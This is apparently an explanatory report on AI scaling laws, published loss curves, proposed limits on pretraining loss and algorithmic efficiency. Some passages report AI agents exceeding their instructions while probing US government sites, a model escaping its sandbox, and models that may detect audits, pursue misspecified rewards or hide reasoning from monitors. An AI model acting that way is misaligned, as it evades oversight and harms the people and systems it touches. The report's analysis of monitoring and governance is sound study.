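Hu and colleagues also trained one version of the network on average token probabilities and another on past accuracy alone. On eight of ten well-known benchmarks, the version trained on averages did worse than the one trained only on past accuracy. The full network, which saw the individual token probabilities, did better than both on all ten. So a model's token probabilities contain information about its abilities, but averaging them into a single number discards much of it.

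This method predicts the rest of a run that has already started. It can't predict how a model ten times larger would perform, which a company needs to know before paying for one. Choosing between training options is also harder than the small average error suggests. The network correctly identified the better of two competing models 76.6% of the time.

### Which forecasts get published

Companies choose which forecasts to publish and have little reason to advertise failures. OpenAI published a graph for one of six groups of programming problems, and Meta showed one of the many benchmarks on which it tested Llama 3. Neither company necessarily hid a failure, and OpenAI did mention that its forecast missed on the easiest problems. But if a company made forecasts for 20 benchmarks and 39% of them turned out to be regular, as in Lourie's collection, it could choose from about eight good graphs,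 and readers wouldn't know about the other twelve.

The same problem affects loss forecasts. If a run's loss strays far from the forecast, engineers may stop the run, fix something and start again, and the published graph will show only the run that worked. The published successes are therefore good evidence that accurate forecasts are possible, but they don't show how often forecasts fail.

In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before large training runs, and hoped others would do the same. Publishing a forecast before the run starts, and the result whether or not it matches, leaves much less room for selective reporting. Marin's registered loss forecasts come closest to this standard, but the runs used about 1/380 of Llama 3's compute.

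## Loss measurements published by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the proposal to limit loss

Until November 2026, the leading companies kept the losses of their largest models secret, apart from a few published forecasts. Outsiders had to judge from products and press reports whether pretraining was still yielding improvements, and by 2025 many thought it no longer was. OpenAI and Anthropic then released several years of loss measurements. OpenAI also proposed that companies agree not to push the loss below certain limits until they could monitor their models better.

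### Doubts about pretraining in 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their companies' next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises these reports and adds that all three companies were shifting effort from pretraining to later stages of training and to inference. In December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, predicted in a conference talk that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. That month, Lee (2024) wrote in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* that the companies had released surprisingly strong smaller models that year, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better.

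The idea soon reached policy research. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that planned AI laws assumed models would become more capable through more pretraining, just as that approach seemed to be reaching its limits. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, added to this impression. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the model used ten times more pretraining compute than its predecessors, and OpenAI then quietly retired it.

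People who said pretraining had stalled could have meant that loss no longer fell as the scaling laws predict, that companies had stopped adding much compute, or that lower loss no longer improved products much. Only the first would contradict the scaling laws, and nobody outside the companies had the measurements to check it.

### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed collection of code from its codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732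 for an unreleased model from November. These losses correspond to a perplexity of 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the unreleased model, where perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

Most of the fall in loss came at the start and end of the period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's products improved a great deal. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3.

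People who found GPT-4.5 disappointing had some justification. Its loss was about 4% below GPT-4's, whereas the 2020 law predicts a fall of 11% for ten times the compute. The comparison is loose, because that law describes web text and has no floor on loss. But pretraining could still achieve more than this one large model's weak result suggested.

Two days later METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The multiple is uncertain because the earlier losses don't follow a straight line closely. They dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then stayed flat for a long time, so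 the average slope depends heavily on how much weight the first model gets. METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Machine-learning researcher Raschka wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that OpenAI's curve confirmed what he had been arguing since 2025. He also wished for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's curve plots loss against time, so it can't be used to test a scaling law. The figures show that loss had not reached its floor in 2024, but they don't show how much compute the later reductions took.

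### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's measurements. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later, and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. He listed these alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the values that 机器之心 reports.

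| Model | Loss (each company's own text and scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
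| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The scores slightly favour Anthropic because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. The November model is the most capable one Anthropic uses internally, and it is almost seven points ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

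### Why the two curves have different scales

OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own test text and unit, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The table therefore does not show that Anthropic's models predict text several times better than OpenAI's.

Even on identical text, a loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes. Its loss is 0.90/4 = 0.225 nats per byte. A second model has a lower loss per token, 0.75 nats, but its tokens average 3 bytes. Its loss is 0.75/3 = 0.25 nats per byte, so it predicts the text less well.

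The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy. They are right about the tokens, since measuring loss per byte is enough. Differences in the test text are harder to remove, because a fair comparison needs a text that neither company has trained on, and OpenAI is unlikely to give its own code to a competitor.

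The same problem can arise within one company's curve. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.878 with the old ones, and there would have been some real progress during the long flat stretch.

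Percentage changes at least remove the difference in units. OpenAI's loss fell by a little over 2% a year before February 2026 and by roughly 19% a year after that. Anthropic's fell by about 6% a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at a rate of about 18% a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model, though more slowly among the released models alone. These rates are rough because they rely on only a few models. They fit METR's view, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never stopped falling.

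### Possible reasons for the faster fall

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could be speeding up all of AI development, including pretraining. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist calls this the usual explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration and disputes it. On the capabilities index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak to help much at that time. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company had one such change, so Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The argument concerns capability scores and can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, but it shows that a company that is catching up can easily look like one that has discovered something new.

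gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, makes a similar argument about the loss itself. It was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining of GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time to fix the problems, apply the accumulated research and use the extra chips that OpenAI had acquired in the meantime. In gw's view this should be the default explanation, and METR should have included it.

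With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 through more compute alone would take about 30 times as much compute. OpenAI has not said how much it used. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That is at most 2.6 times the compute that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model two years earlier, so better methods and data probably account for much of Anthropic's progress.

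The measurement could also mislead. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged that its test collection was small. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would improve their loss on code without making them better at everything else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) provides some evidence against this second objection. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with publicly available parameters on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all more recent than the models' training data. Losses on the three were strongly correlated, and his main result was nearly the same with each. OpenAI's training data may have changed in other ways, but testing on code is probably not the main reason for the steep fall.

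It is harder to explain why capability scores did not speed up along with the loss. METR found no change of trend in early 2026 in either the Epoch index or one of its own. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest that a model's score depends both on its loss and on how well it uses a long series of output tokens, as in a chain of thought. OpenAI may have improved mainly the use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly the loss in 2026, while overall progress stayed steady. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, tests in which models must answer without writing out any reasoning should show an acceleration.

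The catch-up explanation seems the most likely because it accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall, and because the change is weaker at Anthropic, which had no flat period as long. If it is correct, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of research and chips, whereas if AI-assisted research is the cause, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster. Nine months of measurements are too few to tell which explanation is right.

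### Calls to slow down

Both companies published their curves as part of a debate about pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer.

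OpenAI stopped training its latest models later that month. The company had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data in one case and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online in another. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to pause again in future. It had already paused in July, after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI was moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain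 it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in the rules whatever its chief executive believed. A published measurement meets part of this objection, since outsiders can check a promise only if it refers to something measurable.

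### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki suggested pretraining loss as that measurement. He argued that it summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It can also serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and a company can measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A second limit would follow the first, and so on.

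He did not set a number for the first limit, but he expected further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code, along with models that are harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He said he did not know what the new abilities would be. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI's internal model would reach that range in about two and a half to four months, so companies would have little time to reach any agreement. Aubard notes that the proposal came with no signed agreement and no industry-adopted threshold.

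Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed it and thought loss was a natural measure for many possible pacing schemes.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agreed that companies must prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. But he had three objections to using it as a limit.

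One problem with limiting loss is that it doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capabilities index. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which has a higher loss and scores 12 points more. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than ten points with almost no change in loss. Kaplan thinks that a low loss implies at least a certain level of ability, but that a high loss doesn't imply that a model is weak.

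Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a reduction in loss by fitting an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its loss per byte and its release date. He used models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so 52% of the progress would have continued at a constant loss, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A limit on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, and would probably do less, because companies would put more effort into the methods still allowed. Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers reliably to the leading companies' models. Halving the pace would still be a large effect for a single rule, so the limit could be useful despite being incomplete.

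The second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company near the limit could end training with a different learning-rate schedule, add other goals to the training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. A company could do any of these without intending to cheat, and the product might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Making a model look weak on a capabilities index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie.

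A few very bad predictions can noticeably raise the average loss. Suppose one rare kind of token makes up 0.1% of the test text, and a model gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰ where 10⁻³ would be right. The penalty for each such token rises from 6.9 nats to 46, and the average loss rises by 0.039. That is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model, yet users would hardly notice the change. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also says the measure is easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, although he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be simple. Inspectors who could choose their own texts and see the loss on each token would catch such crude manipulation, but gradual changes in training methods would be much harder to police.

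Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining could make models more dangerous. Companies would combine smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, and might move some next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic trains with thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks where a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training amplifies the mistake, and the model may learn to pursue a high score in ways its developers did not want.

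As evidence, Anthropic published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training together. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from the weakest pretrained base to the strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning. It suggests that a stronger pretrained model behaves better after similar training, but the worry about a limit is how a weak one would behave after far more training.

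OpenAI fears the opposite danger, that a model with a lower loss can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. OpenAI found that the number of tasks a model can do without a chain of thought rises as its loss falls, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning showed. Kaplan accepts that lower loss makes models harder to monitor in this way, but argues that better pretraining can also improve the models that do the monitoring. The disagreement between the two companies depends largely on whether monitors improve as fast as the models they watch, which nobody has yet measured.

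### Other things to limit

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how often humans remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on models that the public can't use. Both companies have committed to admitting such evaluators. Kaplan also mentions Amodei's idea that a company should wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

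A company can calculate the capability score only after reinforcement learning, when the model already has whatever abilities the limit was supposed to prevent. Loss is available earlier, and the forecasts described above suggest that a company can often predict it before pretraining starts. This is a good argument for using both measures, which neither company rules out.

Stein-Perlman objects to both approaches because they restrict individual models. While a company waited at a limit, its researchers would keep finding better methods, and progress would jump as soon as the limit was lifted or somebody stole the methods. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to show that continuing is safe. He would prefer to cap the compute that companies can use or, failing that, to require a delay before they deploy new models. Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

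A cap on the compute used for each training run, like the thresholds in existing laws, could miss companies at the frontier. Kaplan thinks methods are improving so quickly that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations for a single training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. A cap would therefore have to cover a company's total compute, including the experiments it runs to learn how to train the next model with less.

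## Comparisons across years: how much progress came from compute

A lead in computing power matters less if better methods and data can substitute for more chips. Language models have gained from better methods, better data and more compute at the same time, so their improvement over the years doesn't by itself show how much each contributed.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

To compare two training methods, researchers ask how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. The compute-equivalent gain is

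gain = compute with the old method / compute with the new method.

If the old method needs 10²² operations to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain is 4.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a scaling law to results from 103 transformers and 127 other models, in which a given amount of compute achieves more each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, or about 22,000 times over the whole period. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold in the same years, so on a logarithmic scale compute contributed roughly 60% of the progress and better methods 40%.

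This estimate is weak because methods were not assigned to models at random. If the groups with the best methods also had the most compute, the fit can misattribute gains from scale to the methods. One later analysis suggests that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 figure about tenfold.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account by experiment for the estimated 22,000-fold saving in compute from better algorithms. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions, including the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the method of encoding word order. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9,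 although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better tokenisers raises the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach's group attribute most of the missing factor to model size, because some improvements save a much larger factor of compute in large runs than in small ones. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted power laws to the remaining, reducible loss. The exponent for compute was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. By these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer without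 the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those improvements save about the same factor at every scale.

The switch from OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule also saves more compute at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the saving, derived from the published Chinchilla equation, gives a factor of about 1.8 at 10²¹ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², a scale they take as typical of notable models in 2023. This assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule until they switched, and for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used.

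| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352 |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Improvements that save the same at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together might reduce the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years. A university group with a few chips would therefore have gained far less from a decade of research on methods than a large company did.

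The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train by the 6ND rule, so the extrapolation covers a more than 50,000-fold increase in compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. That range includes the 2024 estimate. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

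A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach's group tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. Many of its examples come from models released after 2023, when the study's coverage ends. The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply the result to current models, but a weaker argument against the study's account of earlier progress.

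### A worked example

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. In its example, a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. The table adds two points between these, calculated by assuming that the saving grows as a power of compute.

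| Compute used with the new method | Saving | Compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²² | 1.8 | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 10²³ | 2.4 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁵ | 4.0 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

A company that can use 10²⁵ operations has 100,000 times the compute of a laboratory that can use 10²⁰. After both adopt the method, matching their results with the old method would take 364,000 times as much compute for the company as for the laboratory. The method is free to everyone and both gain from it, but it widens the gap between them.

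The small laboratory might not even notice that the method works. With OpenAI's 2020 exponent of 0.05, a 1.1-fold saving in compute lowers the loss by only 0.5%, a gain small enough for a slightly wrong learning rate to hide. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than the old ones in small runs but better in large ones, so a researcher without much compute would reject them.

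An estimate across years can attribute gains to better methods when they came from more compute. If researchers invent the design when the largest runs use 10²² operations, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.8. Once runs reach 10²⁵ operations, the same design reduces compute by a factor of 4, even though nobody has improved it. The estimate also depends on the baseline. In the extrapolations by Gundlach's group, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year only because training runs get larger, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

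Davidson thinks this inflates the companies' own estimates only slightly, but that view rests on a guess that they compare models trained a few months or a year apart. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tried the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations, they might have matched what the 2025 methods do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The error is much smaller than in a comparison across ten years because compute only tripled.

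### Yearly recipes and yearly text

Neither of these studies tested how much progress came from better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with different combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, chosen as typical of what was publicly known at the time. The recipes range from those of GPT-2 to those of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages.

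Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because any fixed text used to measure loss would resemble some of the training collections more than others. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent. Adding them separately explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests that together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

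Gundlach's group put the gain from data lower, at no more than a factor of 3, citing a comparison of older web collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Newer filtering may explain part of the difference. The choice of test may also contribute, since a classifier that selects useful pages could favour text that resembles exam questions.

A run of 10¹⁹ operations is also ten million times smaller than one of 10²⁶. Patel and Han give two reasons why their result might not hold for large models. First, small models have little capacity, so bad text harms them more, whereas a large model may do better with a huge collection of mixed quality than with many passes over a small, clean one. Second, much of the research on recipes was meant to make large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Small runs don't have those problems, so the factor of 3.7 leaves out what may be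 the main benefit of that research. Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic text. The experiment is good evidence that text matters a great deal in small runs, but it can't show how much of the leading companies' progress came from text and how much from recipes.

### Disclosures from Anthropic and Google

Gundlach and colleagues cite Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Starting from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, two years of growth at that rate would bring training compute to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

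Anthropic's models seem to have fallen well below that line, since Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the company's 2026 releases were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that in the same statement he credited many recent gains to better algorithms, not just more compute. He expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers better algorithms the main source of recent gains in ability.

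McCandlish said "most", so some of the largest models could be exceptions. According to the first post in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ and that methods developed since then have cut the compute needed for an equally good model by a factor of about three, to 10²⁶. He also expects Anthropic's next large model to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic is using its better methods to get more from larger runs rather than to avoid them.

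Google gives compute more of the credit. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI has automated some of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company attributed Argon's above-trend capability score to more compute and organisational investment. The two companies' explanations may both be right for their own models.

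### Catching up or staying ahead

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that requirement halves every 8 months, as Ho's group estimated, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model after about 27 months, provided it learns the methods. Much of the world's compute is also outside the leading companies. Epoch AI puts the total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, of which OpenAI used 10% to 15% at the end of 2025 and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. At the speed in the European Commission's worked example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 26,000 of these chips for three months, or 0.13% of the total.

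*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the start-up Magic, reports that a training run costing about $0.5 million matched the pretrained version of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. It also reports that a run ten times larger predicted text better than every open model it was compared with. The saving varies a lot with the subject. It is 48-fold on private code but 21-fold on mathematics papers, and Magic deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. Developers of open models may also have overtrained them, which would make their training look less efficient. Even so, a saving this large suggests that a small company with good methods can compete with a much richer one, at least in the areas it chooses.

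However, the leader keeps advancing during those 27 months. It can use the same methods in larger runs, and if their savings grow with scale, its advantage over the follower increases. It may also keep its own methods secret. Finding them takes compute, as Magic's experience shows. Its gain came from tens of separate changes, and it found that many ideas that improve tiny models don't improve large ones, so it couldn't rely on tests on tiny models alone.

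Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the role of experiments into a formula. It assumes that progress in methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

If AI assistance quadruples research work, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast when compute stays the same and four times as fast when compute also quadruples. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the growth in research compute is counted. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula.

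Anthropic's spending fits this view. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, even though most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Serving customers must account for part of this growth, but research also needs a great deal of compute, as Kaplan noted. A small final training run can therefore follow a very large research programme, and a competitor who sees only the final run will underestimate how much compute it took to learn how to do it.

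Better methods therefore help others match older frontier models more than they help them overtake the current leader. A lead in total compute still helps a company reach a new ability first, but others can catch up within a few years, or sooner if the methods leak. It is less clear how much progress would continue with a fixed amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on chips or energy would slow research on methods considerably, while McCandlish expects faster gains even without much larger training runs. Companies could help settle this by publishing the comparison Davidson describes, in which they train a model with a later year's methods and an earlier year's compute.

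## Company records: how predictable returns shaped fundraising and spending

A company that wants a lead in total compute has to order chips and data centres long before it knows what the resulting models will be worth. Scaling laws make these orders easier to justify. But company documents show that the race between AI companies and the demand for billions of dollars began before OpenAI published its scaling-law fits in January 2020, so the published fits can't explain how the race started.

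### The strategic argument

The argument that leads from scaling laws to a race has four steps:

1. The return on compute can be forecast, so a company can raise a large sum in advance.
2. The exponents are small, so each gain costs a multiple of the last.
3. Few companies can afford more than a few such gains.
4. Each of them fears that a rival will pay, so it pays too.

With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, each 11% cut in the loss takes ten times the compute. If a training run costs $10 million, the next three cuts need runs costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion at constant prices. Very few of the many companies that could pay for the $10 million run could also pay for the $10 billion one.

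However, small exponents also mean that a large lead in compute gives only a small lead in loss. A rival that spends half as much has a loss about 3.5% higher. It would make sense to save money by letting a rival go first, unless a slightly lower loss brings much more valuable abilities, or the leader wins something that a follower can't take away, such as customers. Scaling laws cover neither point. The argument for spending more therefore also depends on a belief that being first is worth a great deal, and OpenAI held that belief before any forecast.

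### OpenAI's emails, 2015 to 2018

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. OpenAI later wrote that Altman and Brockman had initially planned to raise $100 million, but that in early 2017 the founders realised they would need billions of dollars a year, mainly for compute.

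Emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* show how this view developed. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that massive computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people. By June 2017, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

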